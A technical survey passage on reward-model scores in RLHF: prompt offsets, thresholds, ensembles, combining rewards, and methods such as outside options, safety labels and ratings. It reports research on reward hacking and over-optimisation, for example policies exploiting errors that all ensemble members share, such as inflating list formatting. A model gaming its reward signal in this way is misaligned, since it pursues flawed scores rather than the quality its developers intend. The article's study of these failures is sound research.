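Using a fixed threshold is riskier than keeping a fixed share of responses, because a change in the overall level of the scores also changes how many responses pass. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split the HelpSteer prompts into halves and set a threshold for each reward model that kept 30 percent of the responses in one half. These thresholds kept 26 to 35 percent of the responses in the other half. On HelpSteer2, the same thresholds kept 46 to 60 percent of the responses for five of the six reward models and 32 to 33 percent for the sixth, Skywork (Llama-3.1-8B).

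A higher pass rate isn't always a mistake, since the new dataset may contain better responses. The ratings of the responses that passed suggest that this partly explains the higher rate. For four reward models, the proportion of passing responses rated below 2 stayed within 5 percentage points of its earlier value. But for DPA it rose from as little as 0.4 percent to 8 percent, and Tulu-3 had a similar increase. A developer who applies a threshold to new prompts should rate a sample of the responses that pass.

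It is also unclear how much a trained policy gains from better selection. The researchers filtered one pool of training data by raw scores and again by centred scores, keeping 30 percent each time. The two selections shared a little under half of their examples. The researchers then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter language model on each selection with DPO. Two larger language models compared the resulting policies, and neither judge preferred one over the other.

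This was a weak test. Both policies won only 50 to 51 percent of comparisons with the model they started from, so training had barely changed the quality of the responses. The judges were also unreliable. One gave the same verdict after the two responses swapped places on 22 to 27 percent of prompts, and the other on 8 to 12 percent. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the gain in average rating carries over to policies.

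### Good agreement across prompts can hide poor choices

A score can also be informative across prompts but bad at ranking responses to the same prompt. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) examined this case with language models that rate responses directly, without a reward model's pairwise training. GPT-5 rated four responses to each of 5,000 chatbot prompts from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared these ratings with reference scores supplied with the data.

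Across all responses, the correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.47, which many developers would accept. It was 0.27 after subtracting each prompt's average from both sets. Choosing among the four responses by the judge's ratings gave only 21 percent of the improvement that a perfect choice would make over a random one. The judge found the best response for 31.6 percent of prompts, compared with 25 percent expected by chance.

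The variance explains the difference. Prompt averages account for 74 percent of the variance in the judge's ratings and 81 percent in the reference scores. The overall correlation adds up a part from between prompts and a part from within them:

0.47 = r_between × √(0.74 × 0.81) + 0.27 × √(0.26 × 0.19)

The second term is only 0.06. Almost all of the agreement came from recognising which prompts generally had good responses, which does not help choose among responses to one prompt.

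Ties made it harder to choose between responses, because GPT-5 used only about 20 different ratings and gave two responses to the same prompt the same rating 67 percent of the time. When Landesberg had it compare two responses directly, it captured 61 percent of the possible improvement, up from 21 percent when it rated the same pairs separately. That gain didn't carry over to a stricter test with four responses and a limited budget.

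The pattern held for five judges on a sample of 500 prompts, though its severity varied. The best, GPT-5.2, had a correlation of 0.87 overall and 0.70 within prompts, and captured 69 percent of the possible improvement. For Gemini-2.5-flash, the figures were 0.47, 0.27 and 24 percent.

The failure Landesberg found is the opposite of the one Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found. A developer who will use scores for best-of-n should test how well the model ranks responses within each prompt, and one who will filter a dataset should test the quality of what the filter keeps, because the model that does best on one test may not do best on the other.

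### Average scores as a measure of a language model

Developers sometimes rank language models by their average reward model score. This avoids the offset if every model answers the same prompts, because each prompt's offset then raises or lowers all the models' averages equally. Suppose model P writes the better response to each of the developer's prompts and model Q the worse one:

| Prompts used | Average for P | Average for Q | The same, after adding 10 to prompt B |
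|---|---|---|---|
| Both models answer both prompts | 4 | 2 | 9 and 7 |
| P answers only B, Q answers only A | 1 | 5 | 11 and 5 |

In the first row, P leads by 2 points whatever the offset. In the second row, Q leads by 4 points although it is worse at both tasks, because the offset reverses the result. A milder form of this can happen if both models answer sums and poems but in different proportions, for example when each model's scores come from its own users.

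Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested whether scores can be compared across prompts, using five language models and four sets of prompts that differed in features such as length and topic. In each of 20 trials, they assigned each language model to a set at random and ranked the five by average score. The ranking differed from the one based on all the prompts in 0 to 12 of the 20 trials, depending on the reward model. Centring the scores didn't clearly bring the rankings closer to a separate judge's verdicts.

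Score gaps between two models can differ in importance even when both models answer the same prompts. A few prompts with very large gaps can determine which model has the higher average, and a large gap may only mean that the difference between the responses is easy to see. A model can also have the higher average but score lower most of the time. Suppose P's responses to a prompt score 0 nine times out of ten and 30 once, while Q's always score 2. P has the higher average, 3 against 2, but Q's response scores higher 90 percent of the time.

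Hasanaliyev and colleagues show when averages are a safe guide to win rates. If both models' scores for a prompt have tails no heavier than a bell curve with standard deviation s, and their averages differ by d, the model with the higher average wins with a probability of at least

1 − e^(−d² / 4s²)

This bound is 89 percent at d = 3s but only 22 percent at d = s. The second value is too low to be useful, since a model that wins less than half the time could also satisfy it.

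## Can scores from different reward models be averaged or added?

Developers who distrust a single reward model often combine the scores of several. If a model adds the same offset to the score of every response to a prompt, the offset can't change which response has the highest average score. But the average gives more weight to models with larger gaps between their scores for different responses. With other ways of combining scores, such as taking the lowest, which response comes out on top can depend entirely on the offsets.

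Two reward models trained on the same preference pairs may have different offsets, because the training loss leaves them free. Their gaps may also differ in size, for example because one model trained for longer. Suppose the first model scores two answers to prompt A 7 and 5, while the second scores them −4 and −3. A cautious developer might rate each answer by its lower score, so that an answer does well only if both models score it highly. But both of the lower scores come from the second model, so it alone determines the choice:

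| Second model's scores | Lower score for each answer | Average for each answer |
|---|---|---|
| −4 and −3 | −4 and −3 (second answer wins) | 1.5 and 1 (first answer wins) |
| 6 and 7, after adding 10 | 6 and 5 (first answer wins) | 6.5 and 6 (first answer wins) |
| −12 and −9, after tripling | −12 and −9 (second answer wins) | −2.5 and −2 (second answer wins) |

Adding 10 to all of the second model's scores doesn't change its ranking or its training loss, but it reverses the choice when each answer is judged by the lower of its two scores. Choosing by the average gives the same answer as before, because the gap between the two answers' averages is the average of the two models' gaps, here (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5 in favor of the first answer. Tripling the second model's scores changes this gap to (2 − 3)/2 = −0.5, so the second answer wins.

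The median has the same weakness as the minimum. If three models' levels are far apart, the median is always the score from the model whose level is in the middle. Some developers subtract the standard deviation of the models' scores from the average to penalise disagreement, but differences in offset also count as disagreement. With two models, this method gives the lower of the two scores.

### A penalty on each pair's total

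Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, made this argument about offsets and proposed a remedy. They added a penalty to the Bradley-Terry loss for each preference pair:

η × (r_chosen + r_rejected)²

where η is a small positive number. Scores of 7 and 5 add up to 12. Subtracting 6 from both gives 1 and −1, which removes the penalty and leaves the gap at 2. The second model's scores become −0.5 and 0.5 in the same way. The lower scores are now −0.5 for the first answer and −1 for the second, so the first answer wins, as it does with the average.

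The penalty puts zero halfway between the scores of the two responses in a training pair, even if both responses are bad. It makes different models' score levels more alike, but it doesn't make the gaps between their scores equally large. Eisenstein and colleagues note that reward models trained on pointwise labels don't need the penalty, because those labels already determine the level.

To measure how much ensembles help, the researchers trained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes: 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. The five models at each size differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of training text. The researchers then turned each model into a reward model five times with different seeds, giving 25 reward models per task and size. The reward models for summarising Reddit posts and answering helpfully were trained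 on preference pairs, while those for writing factually accurate summaries were trained on pointwise labels.

The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on familiar data. At the largest size, they ranked 71.4 percent of the Reddit summary pairs correctly, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But two models with different initial training disagreed on the best of 16 responses more than half the time on both preference tasks.

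Each ensemble combined five reward models. On Reddit summaries, best-of-n with the largest models produced these win rates against the starting policy, as judged by a larger reward model:

| Reward used for selection | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single reward model, on average | 85.3% |
| Average of five models with the same initial training | 87.3% |
| Average of five models with different initial training | 90% |

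Averaging the scores was usually the best or nearly the best way to combine them, and taking the minimum was worse overall. Ensembles also made over-optimisation less common in reinforcement learning, especially if their members had different initial training.

Ensembles didn't prevent errors that all their members shared. In the helpfulness data, about 8 percent of both preferred and rejected responses were lists. After reinforcement learning, the share rose to roughly 50 percent for the ensemble and for three of its five members. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and the policy trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers.

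### Centring penalties in 2026

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, used a similar penalty for reward models trained on mathematical web text. They split each text in two and treated the real continuation as the chosen response and continuations of other texts as rejected ones. Their penalty squares each score separately. For two scores,

r₁² + r₂² = ½(r₁ + r₂)² + ½(r₁ − r₂)²

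The first term is half the squared sum that Eisenstein and colleagues penalised, and the second penalises the gap between the scores. For scores of 7 and 5, the total is 72 + 2 = 74. Shifting the scores to 1 and −1 removes the 72 but leaves the 2, which falls only if the gap narrows, so this penalty also shrinks gaps.

The best average gain on RewardBench 2 during training was 7.7 points with the penalty and 6.4 without it. In a best-of-n test on school maths problems, the best gain was a little over 5 points with the penalty and 2.8 without it. As n grew, the reward model trained without the penalty selected worse answers, and its accuracy eventually fell below that of a random choice.

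Since offsets don't affect best-of-n, the penalty must have changed what the network learned about the responses. Fan and colleagues suggest it reduced the number of bad responses with extremely high scores.

### Errors that averaging can't remove

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, separate offsets from the errors that a search can exploit. They write each model's score, after rescaling, as

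score = true quality + prompt offset + error for this response

The average offset doesn't affect best-of-n, but the average error can, because it differs between responses. If J models have errors with the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is

σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

If each model's error has variance σ² = 1 and the errors of any two models have correlation ρ = 0.5, averaging five models lowers the variance to 0.6, and no number of models can lower it below 0.5. In one audit, averaging four models reduced the variance only as much as averaging about 1.5 independent models would. This figure may be too low, because the researchers measured errors against another learned judge, and Afrin and Shihab prove that random errors in such a judge cannot be distinguished from errors shared by all the models.

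Comparing the models' scores doesn't reveal an error they all share. If every model scores answers with lists 2 points too high, the scores are the same as they would be if those answers really were 2 points better. Developers therefore need outside evidence of quality, such as results from a program that checks answers.

Searching harder makes errors more costly. If large errors are about as rare as under a bell curve with variance v, the expected loss in quality compared with the best of K candidates is at most

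2 × √(2v log K)

Going from 4 candidates to 64 raises this limit by 73 percent.

Afrin and Shihab also compared ways of combining five reward models on school maths problems. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 test problems. For 44 of the problems, at least one answer was correct. Choosing the answer with the highest average score gave a correct answer for 12 problems, and choosing the one with the highest minimum score did so for 13. Using only the model that had done best on separate problems gave a correct answer for 9. No method was clearly better than averaging. Across all the models, using five together did slightly better than using one alone.

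Subtracting a baseline from each model's scores for each prompt also makes their minimum meaningful. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) does this with scores implied by DPO policies. It subtracts each policy's average implied score on other responses to the same prompt, then takes the lowest value across policies.

### Adding rewards for different aims

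Developers may also add scores that measure different things, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Offsets again cancel within a prompt, but the size of each model's gaps acts as a hidden weight. Suppose a reward model scores four responses and a checklist gives each a 0 or a 1:

| Preference score | Checklist | Plain sum | Sum after standardising each reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 6 | +0.34 |
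| 2 | 0 | 2 | −0.55 |
| −2 | 1 | −1 | +0.55 |
| −6 | 1 | −5 | −0.34 |

When the scores are simply added, the checklist doesn't affect the ranking. In the last column, each reward is standardised as in GRPO before the rewards are added, and the third response ranks first. GRPO itself standardises only the total, and *GDPO* (2026) proposed standardising each reward separately. *Two is better than one* (2026) found that without this change, one of its two rewards influenced training about ten times as strongly as the other. In image generation, *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) used the method to combine a Bradley-Terry score with a checklist, and both rewards rose. Training on either reward alone lowered the other.

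*DARC* (2026) standardises each reward model's scores separately for each prompt, which removes the prompt offset. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses the mean and standard deviation of the whole batch, so differences between prompt offsets remain. However, standardising by prompt inflates tiny gaps between scores, because it divides by the standard deviation of that prompt's scores, as GRPO does.

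### Good on both counts

Even when both rewards have suitable weights, a high score on one can make up for a low score on the other. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, replace each score with

log σ(score − score of a reference response)

They call a response good if an annotator would prefer it to the reference response. The probability of that preference is σ(score − reference score), as in PAR, the method of Fu and colleagues. Subtracting the reference score cancels the prompt offset.

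The logarithm comes from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by e^(reward/β). If β is 1 and the reward is the logarithm of the probability that the response is good, the multiplier is that probability. The best policy then produces what the reference policy would produce if developers kept only its good responses.

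For two aims, the sum of the logarithms is the logarithm of the product of the two probabilities. If the two judgements of a given response are independent, this product is the probability that the response is good on both counts. Wang and colleagues compare two responses:

| Probability of beating the reference on each aim | Sum of the score gaps | Probability of "good" on both |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 90% | 4.39 | 81% |
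| 45% and 99% | 4.39 | 45% |

The ordinary sum gives the responses equal scores. With the transformed rewards and β at 1, training favours the first response by a factor of 1.8. The independence assumption matters, though, because if 90 percent of annotators find a response helpful and 90 percent find it harmless, anywhere from 80 to 90 percent may find it both.

The transformation also reduces the gain from improving a response that is already good. Raising a score from 4 points below the reference to 2 below adds 1.89 to the reward, while raising it from 2 above to 4 above adds 0.11. PAR's reward also levels off at high scores, but it cannot fall below zero. The log-transformed reward has no lower limit, so a very bad result on one aim can outweigh any success on the other.

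Wang and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference for harmlessness, and an estimate of the 85th percentile of the starting policy's scores as the reference for helpfulness. Lowering the reference for one aim makes that aim easier to satisfy and shifts training towards the other, so the references act as weights.

The main experiment combined two reward models with 220 million parameters each. A response counted as a win if a larger reward model scored it above the starting policy's median on both aims. The transformed sum produced more wins than the best weighted sum of raw scores, both in best-of-n and in reinforcement learning. The advantage was largest when the policy had moved far from its starting point. But the larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the two smaller ones, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that such an evaluator can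 miss over-optimisation that an independent judge detects.

Another test, on helpfulness alone, shows why the reference response is needed. Subtracting the reference response's score without taking the log-sigmoid made no difference, as expected, because it shifts every score for a prompt by the same amount. Taking the log-sigmoid of the raw score gave worse results than ordinary training. That version uses zero as the reference score for every prompt, and zero has no fixed meaning for a reward model trained on pairs.

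### Llama 2's safety cut-off

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of language models, describes a reward that switches between two reward models' scores instead of adding them. One model scored helpfulness and the other safety, and the logistic function converted both scores to values between 0 and 1. The policy's reward came from the safety score if that score was below 0.15 or if developers had tagged the prompt as likely to lead to unsafe responses. Otherwise it came from the helpfulness score.

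On Meta's safety test set, 89 percent of the responses below the cut-off were unsafe (a precision of 0.89), but 45 percent of all unsafe responses scored above it (a recall of 0.55). The tags on risky prompts provided a second safeguard.

If the reward model were trained only on pairs, whether a response passes this cut-off would depend on the prompt offset. A safety score of 0.15 corresponds to a raw score of −1.73. An offset of 2 would raise the raw score to 0.27, which the logistic function converts to a safety score of 0.57, and the response would easily pass.

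But Llama 2's safety model also learned from pointwise labels. Annotators recorded whether each response in a pair was safe, and an extra term in the loss trained the model to tell safe responses from unsafe ones. With this term, the share of unsafe responses scoring below 0.5 rose from 73.0 to 90.4 percent, while pairwise accuracy rose only from 63.7 to 64.5 percent. The share scoring below 0.5 would also rise if the model scored everything lower, so the increase doesn't prove that the model got better at separating safe responses from unsafe ones.

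The switch also puts safety scores and helpfulness scores on one scale. On an untagged prompt, an unsafe response with a safety score of 0.14 gets a reward of 0.14, while a safe but useless response with a helpfulness score of 0.05 gets only 0.05. In one of the report's examples, an explanation of how to set up a Ponzi scheme has a safety score of 0.21 and a helpfulness score of 0.98. Since 0.21 is above the cut-off, its reward would be 0.98 unless developers had tagged the prompt.

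## How can a reward model be given a meaningful zero and a common scale?

The safe/unsafe labels gave Llama 2's safety cut-off a meaning that same-prompt pairs alone can't supply, because such pairs leave the prompt offset free. To learn whether a response is acceptable, or how a poem compares with a sum, developers have to ask labellers a different question:

| Question for labellers | What zero then means | What one point then means |
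|---|---|---|
| Which response do you choose, or do you reject them all? | Annotators choose the response as often as they reject everything | The odds of choosing the response over rejecting everything rise 2.7-fold |
| Which response is more harmful, and is each one safe? | "Safe" and "unsafe" are equally likely | The odds of "unsafe" rise 2.7-fold |
| How good is this response, from 0 to 4? | The lowest rating | One step on the rating scale |
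| Which of these responses to different prompts is better? | Nothing, but all prompts share the same zero | The odds of preference rise 2.7-fold |
| Is this response correct? (for a small sample, after training) | The response is certainly wrong | The response is certainly correct |

### An extra choice: none of these

*Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) borrows an idea from economists' models of choice, in which a shopper can leave without buying anything. The annotator sees one or more responses to a prompt and can also choose "none of these is acceptable", which is called the outside option.

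Each choice, including "none", has a fixed score plus random noise, and the annotator picks the one with the largest total. The noise follows a Gumbel distribution, which gives the Bradley-Terry formula when there are only two choices. The choice probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so Rho and Lee subtract the score of "none" from all the others, which puts "none" at zero. With two responses,

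P(response 1) = e^(r₁) / (1 + e^(r₁) + e^(r₂))
P(none) = 1 / (1 + e^(r₁) + e^(r₂))

Dividing the first line by the second and taking the logarithm gives

r₁ = log(P(response 1) / P(none))

The score is therefore the log-odds of choosing the response over rejecting everything. As in Bradley-Terry training, the loss is the negative log of the probability the model assigned to the annotator's choice.

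The prompt offset no longer cancels. With scores of 1 and −1 for the two poems, the formula predicts that 67 percent of annotators will choose the first poem, 9 percent the second, and 24 percent neither. Adding 10 to both scores leaves the gap at 2, but the formula now predicts that annotators will reject both poems only once in about 68,000 choices. If they actually reject both a quarter of the time, training will lower the scores again.

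A score of zero marks the standard annotators apply to that prompt. Rho and Lee expect the standard to be stricter for a factual question than for a creative request, where people tolerate small errors. An arithmetic answer and a poem that both score 1 have the same chance of acceptance, which is 73 percent if an annotator sees each by itself. But the arithmetic answer may have had to meet a much stricter standard, so equal scores don't mean equal quality. A developer can use these scores to remove unacceptable responses from a pool, but not to decide which of two acceptable responses to different prompts is better.

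The formula also assumes that the relative odds of two choices don't depend on what else is on offer, which is the axiom from which Luce derived the Bradley-Terry model. Similar responses break this assumption. Suppose annotators reject a mediocre poem half the time when they see it alone, so its score is 0. If they see it next to a near-copy, they will still reject both about half the time, because anyone who dislikes the poem will dislike the copy. The formula fits this only if

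1 / (1 + 2e^r) = 0.5

which gives r = −0.69. The same poem now scores below zero. Rho and Lee consider the assumption a tolerable approximation, and say that tasks with correlated alternatives call for a richer noise model.

Developers must also keep the share of rejections in the data unchanged. Suppose annotators reject both responses half the time and choose each of them a quarter of the time. A developer who discards half the rejections to balance the data raises every score by log 2, or 0.69. Discarding all the rejections removes all information about the level of the scores. According to Rho and Lee, this happened with *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a 2024 dataset whose annotators could indicate that neither response was valid. Its developers removed those cases when they cleaned the data.

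### A test on film reviews

Rho and Lee tested the method on a narrow task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone. They used a language model with 270 million parameters and simulated the annotators. A sentiment classifier gave each continuation a true score between −1 and 1. For each choice, the simulation added noise to the scores of two continuations and to the outside option's score of zero, then recorded the option with the highest total. They trained a reward model on 10,000 of these choices.

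The simulated annotators were very noisy compared with the range of true scores. If they saw a continuation alone, they would reject it 27 percent of the time even when it had the highest possible score.

Ordinary best-of-n became less reliable as n grew, although the average true score improved. With one response per prompt, there were 104 false acceptances, meaning selected responses that the reward model scored above zero but the sentiment classifier scored below zero. With 32 responses per prompt, there were 210. The best of 32 responses is more likely than a single response to have a high score because of a scoring error.

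Rho and Lee therefore raise the threshold as the number of responses grows. They collect the scores of responses to hard prompts, for which the policy rarely writes anything acceptable. If 90 percent of those scores are below zero, they set the threshold for the best of 16 responses at the 99.3rd percentile of the scores. Because 0.993^16 is about 0.9, the best of 16 is then as likely to fall below its threshold as a single response is to fall below zero.

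In the test, the policy wrote 16 continuations and stopped if the best scored above 0.599. Otherwise it wrote 16 more and needed a score above 0.748. These were the results for 2,000 cases:

| | Best of 32, threshold of zero | Two rounds of 16, raised thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable responses that passed | 210 | 63 |
| Acceptable responses that failed | 74 | 548 |
| Share of passing responses that were acceptable | 88.0% | 94.3% |

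False acceptances fell by 70 percent, but the system withheld more than three extra acceptable responses for each unacceptable one it stopped. This may be worthwhile for a medical chatbot but not for a writing aid.

The baseline appears to be the same reward model with a threshold of zero, so the 70 percent measures the effect of raising the threshold, not the benefit of the outside option itself. The baseline's results are a better test of the learned zero, and they are mixed. Of the 387 unacceptable responses that best-of-32 selected, 210 scored above zero, so a reward model can still put a response on the wrong side of the zero that an outside option defines.

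### Labels for safe and unsafe

Annotators can also classify each response as well as comparing the two. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai, Pan and colleagues used separate comparisons for helpfulness and harm. For harm, annotators said which of two responses was worse and whether each response was safe. The researchers trained a cost model on these answers, with higher scores for more harmful responses. Its loss for one pair is

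−log σ(c_worse − c_better) − log σ(s_worse × c_worse) − log σ(s_better × c_better)

where c is a response's cost, and s is 1 if the response is unsafe and −1 if it is safe. The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss. The other two are a classifier's loss, and they fix the level.

Suppose both responses in a pair are unsafe and have costs of 2 and 1. The three loss terms are then 0.313, 0.127 and 0.313. Subtracting 3 from both costs leaves the first term unchanged but raises the others to 1.313 and 2.127, because the costs are now negative and both unsafe responses are classified as safe. The sign of the cost therefore separates the classes, and a cost of zero means that "safe" and "unsafe" are equally likely.

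Each response's cost has to fit two kinds of judgement, whether the response is unsafe and whether it is worse than another, and these can conflict. Suppose 99 percent of annotators call one response unsafe and 95 percent call another unsafe. The matching costs are 4.6 and 2.9, which predict that 84 percent will find the first response worse. If nearly everyone finds it worse, no pair of costs fits all the labels. The fitted costs are then a compromise, and a point of cost is only roughly a point of log-odds.

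Reinforcement learning in *Safe RLHF* requires a cost model with a meaningful zero. The policy is trained to maximise its helpfulness score while keeping its average cost below a limit, and the training algorithm puts more weight on cost whenever the average exceeds the limit. The limit would be meaningless if the cost model were trained only on pairwise comparisons, because these don't determine where zero lies. Even with a meaningful zero, a policy can meet the limit on average and still produce some extremely harmful responses. For example, if nine responses in ten have a cost of −3 and the tenth has a cost of 20, the average is −0.7, which satisfies a limit of zero.

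### Asking for a rating

Ratings give information about the level of every response, not only about which side of a line it falls on. A labeller rates the response from, say, 0 to 4, and training minimises

(score − rating)²

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used this loss, and their reward models made better pooled selections when they learned the correct average rating for each prompt.

The usual objection to ratings is that people use rating scales inconsistently. One labeller may give a 4 where another would give a 3, and the same person may become stricter over a long day. This inconsistency affects the level of the scores more than the ranking. If one labeller rates all the responses to a prompt, a habit of giving an extra point raises every score equally, which is a prompt offset. Such habits average out if developers assign labellers to prompts at random, but if one generous labeller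 rates all the poems, the reward model learns to give poems an extra point.

Squared error also treats every step of the scale as the same size. The step from 0 to 1 counts as much as the step from 3 to 4, although the labellers may have meant the first as a change from "useless" to "poor" and the second as a change from "good" to "perfect".

### Training on ratings and pairs together

Preference pairs are easier to collect than good ratings, so developers often combine the two. *HelpSteer2-Preference* added preference labels to a dataset that already had ratings. Its best reward model was trained on ratings first and then on pairs, and scored 94.1 on RewardBench. The order affects the absolute level of the scores, because the pairwise stage does nothing to preserve the zero set by the ratings.

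Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, train on both at once. Their network has two output layers. One produces a single score and learns from pairs, while the other predicts ratings for several attributes, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. The loss is

−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) + the sum over attributes of (predicted rating − actual rating)²

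The two data sources don't need to share prompts or responses.

Training a reward model jointly on preference pairs and rated responses improved the rankings from both of its outputs. With a 7-billion-parameter model, 40,000 pairs and about 20,000 rated responses, the average of the predicted ratings ranked 79.9 percent of RewardBench pairs correctly, up from 66.0 percent for a model trained only on ratings. In a smaller model, joint training raised the accuracy of the output trained on pairs from 64.2 to 71.0 percent. An ordinary reward model led to over-optimisation in some of the reinforcement learning and best-of-n tests, while the true reward kept rising with the jointly trained model.

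These results don't show that the output trained on pairs has a meaningful zero. Its loss still contains only differences, so ratings can influence its level only through the parts of the network that both outputs share. Zhang and colleagues do prove a link between the two outputs:

average predicted rating ≥ c × pairwise score − ε

with constants c and ε. If c were 0.5 and ε were 1, a pairwise score of 6 would guarantee an average rating of at least 2. But the theorem assumes that the network's internal numbers are bounded, and in that case some value of ε always makes the inequality true. It is informative only if ε is small, and the theorem doesn't ensure that. A developer who needs a level should use the predicted ratings.

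### Ratings as ordered categories

Ordinal reward models use the order of the ratings without assuming that the steps between them are equal. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a model that gives a probability to each possible rating of a response. For a preference pair, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the chosen response gets the higher rating:

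P(chosen beats rejected) = Σ P(chosen gets k) × P(rejected gets less than k)

On a scale from 1 to 3, if the chosen response has probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and the rejected one has 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the sum is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.63.

A fixed scale doesn't by itself determine how high the ratings are. On a nine-step scale, the loss is zero when the chosen response is certain to get 2 and the rejected one is certain to get 1, and also when they are certain to get 9 and 8. The paper shows that the loss tends to push chosen responses towards the top and rejected ones towards the bottom, so a high rating may mean only that the response was preferred to the one it was compared with.

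The paper therefore labels some responses "good", "normal" or "bad", and trains the model to put its probability in the matching part of the scale. Developers can mix these responses with ordinary preference pairs. The labels raised average accuracy on three benchmarks by 0.3 to 1.0 percentage points, depending on model size. Pairwise accuracy is a weak test of this idea because it doesn't depend on the absolute level of the scores.

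### Ratings from users' next messages

*WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses a user's next message to infer how satisfied they were with a chatbot's response, instead of asking anyone for a rating. The conversations come from WildChat, a public collection. In a sample of 10,000 conversations, 82 percent of the follow-up messages expressed no opinion, 17 percent were negative and 1 percent were positive.

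A language model sorted the messages into categories, and the researchers removed the neutral ones. This left about 186,000 responses with four levels: the user rejected the response (1), corrected an error (2), engaged with it (3) or was clearly satisfied (4). The reward model learns to estimate three probabilities, that the level is above 1, above 2 and above 3, each with the ordinary classifier loss. The score is

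1 + P(level above 1) + P(level above 2) + P(level above 3)

With probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6, which is the expected level.

Training doesn't assume equal steps between the levels, but the score does, because it averages the numbers 1 to 4. A score of 2.5 can mean that half of users would correct the response and half would engage with it, or that half would reject it and half would be delighted.

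User satisfaction is also a poor standard for some responses, because people often complain when a chatbot correctly refuses a dangerous request. Peng and colleagues had a language model look for these cases, and it changed only 572 labels. Without this step, their 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 90.4 to 28.5 percent on prompts that call for a refusal and rose from 72.0 to 97.0 percent on harmless prompts that call for an answer. The developers' view of what users should accept therefore strongly affected how the model scored refusals.

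Individual users have their own standards, just as paid labellers do, but collecting feedback from many users may help average these out. With the same amount of data, reward models ranked responses better when the feedback came from ten times as many users.

The first of the paper's two tests of what the scores mean concerns the gap between two responses' scores. The researchers used half of a benchmark's pairs to fit a formula that converts this gap into a probability that the model ranked the pair correctly. On the other half, WildReward's expected calibration error was 2.76 percent, compared with 8.81 percent for ArmoRM. A developer can therefore use WildReward's gaps to judge how far to trust a ranking. Keeping only pairs with a gap above 0.2 left about half of them and raised accuracy to 87 percent. Both results concern differences between scores, so they don't show that a response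 with a score of 3 deserves that score.

The second test compares responses across prompts. It uses 948 held-out responses with positive or negative feedback and measures how often a positive one outscores a negative one. WildReward did clearly better than several conventional reward models. This is direct evidence that its scores are more consistent across prompts, but the test favours WildReward because much the same procedure labelled the test responses and the training data. The measure also depends only on the order of the scores, so adding 10 points to every score wouldn't change it. A developer would still have to check any threshold against separate labels.

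WildReward also worked well as a training signal. An 8-billion-parameter language model averaged 58.1 on six benchmarks before training, 60.4 after training with ArmoRM's scores and 62.6 after training with WildReward's. But the training used the highest- and lowest-scored of eight responses to each prompt, so it tested the ranking and not the common scale.

### Can people compare a poem with a sum?

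The Bradley-Terry formula does not require the two responses in a pair to answer the same prompt. If annotators compare responses to different prompts, those comparisons join the separate parts of the comparison graph. Suppose the answers to the sum score 7 and 5, and 88 percent of annotators prefer the better poem to the worse answer. The better poem must then score 2 points more than the worse answer, so both poems move up by 6, from 1 and −1 to 7 and 5. If only 12 percent prefer it, the better poem scores 3 and both poems move up by 2.

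Developers don't need a comparison for every pair of prompts. In the simple reward model with one feature for correctness and another for poems, the weight on the poem feature cancelled whenever both responses shared a prompt. It doesn't cancel when annotators compare a poem with a sum, so the model can learn the weight from a sample of such comparisons and apply it to other prompts. These comparisons put scores on a common scale but don't set a zero, because adding 10 to every score for every prompt leaves the differences between scores unchanged. An outside option or a set of good/bad labels could set the zero.

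Sun and colleagues argue that cross-prompt pairs also give more accurate labels. In their model, an annotator chooses the better response with probability σ(β × gap), where β measures how discerning the annotator is. They show that if the scores for a prompt follow a bell curve with variance v, accuracy depends on β²v:

| β²v | Share of correct labels |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67.5% |
| 2 | 72.5% |
| 4 | 77.8% |
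| 10 | 84.3% |

Responses to different prompts usually differ more in quality than responses to the same prompt, because the prompts' averages differ too. If those averages vary as much as the responses to a single prompt do, the variance of the difference in quality doubles, and accuracy rises from 67.5 to 72.5 percent. Sun and colleagues prove that cross-prompt pairs are at least as accurate on average under two assumptions. They assume that the scores for each prompt follow a symmetric curve with one peak, which differs between prompts only in centre and width, and that accuracy rises with the gap between scores at a diminishing rate.

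The theorem also assumes that an annotator is as discerning across prompts as within them. If comparing a poem with an arithmetic answer halves β, β²v falls to a quarter of its value. In the example, it drops from 2 to 0.5, and the cross-prompt labels are less accurate than the same-prompt ones.

In experiments by Sun and colleagues, reward models trained on 40,000 cross-prompt pairs chose better responses in best-of-n than those trained on same-prompt pairs. The advantage was largest when the two responses to each prompt were similar in quality. To create such pairs, they took the two middle-ranked responses out of ten. Training on these pairs in the usual way often failed to produce a useful reward model. When the researchers instead paired the best response with the worst, cross-prompt comparisons made little difference. Randomly drawn pairs were about as similar in quality as the middle-ranked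 ones, which suggests that cross-prompt comparisons could also help with ordinary datasets.

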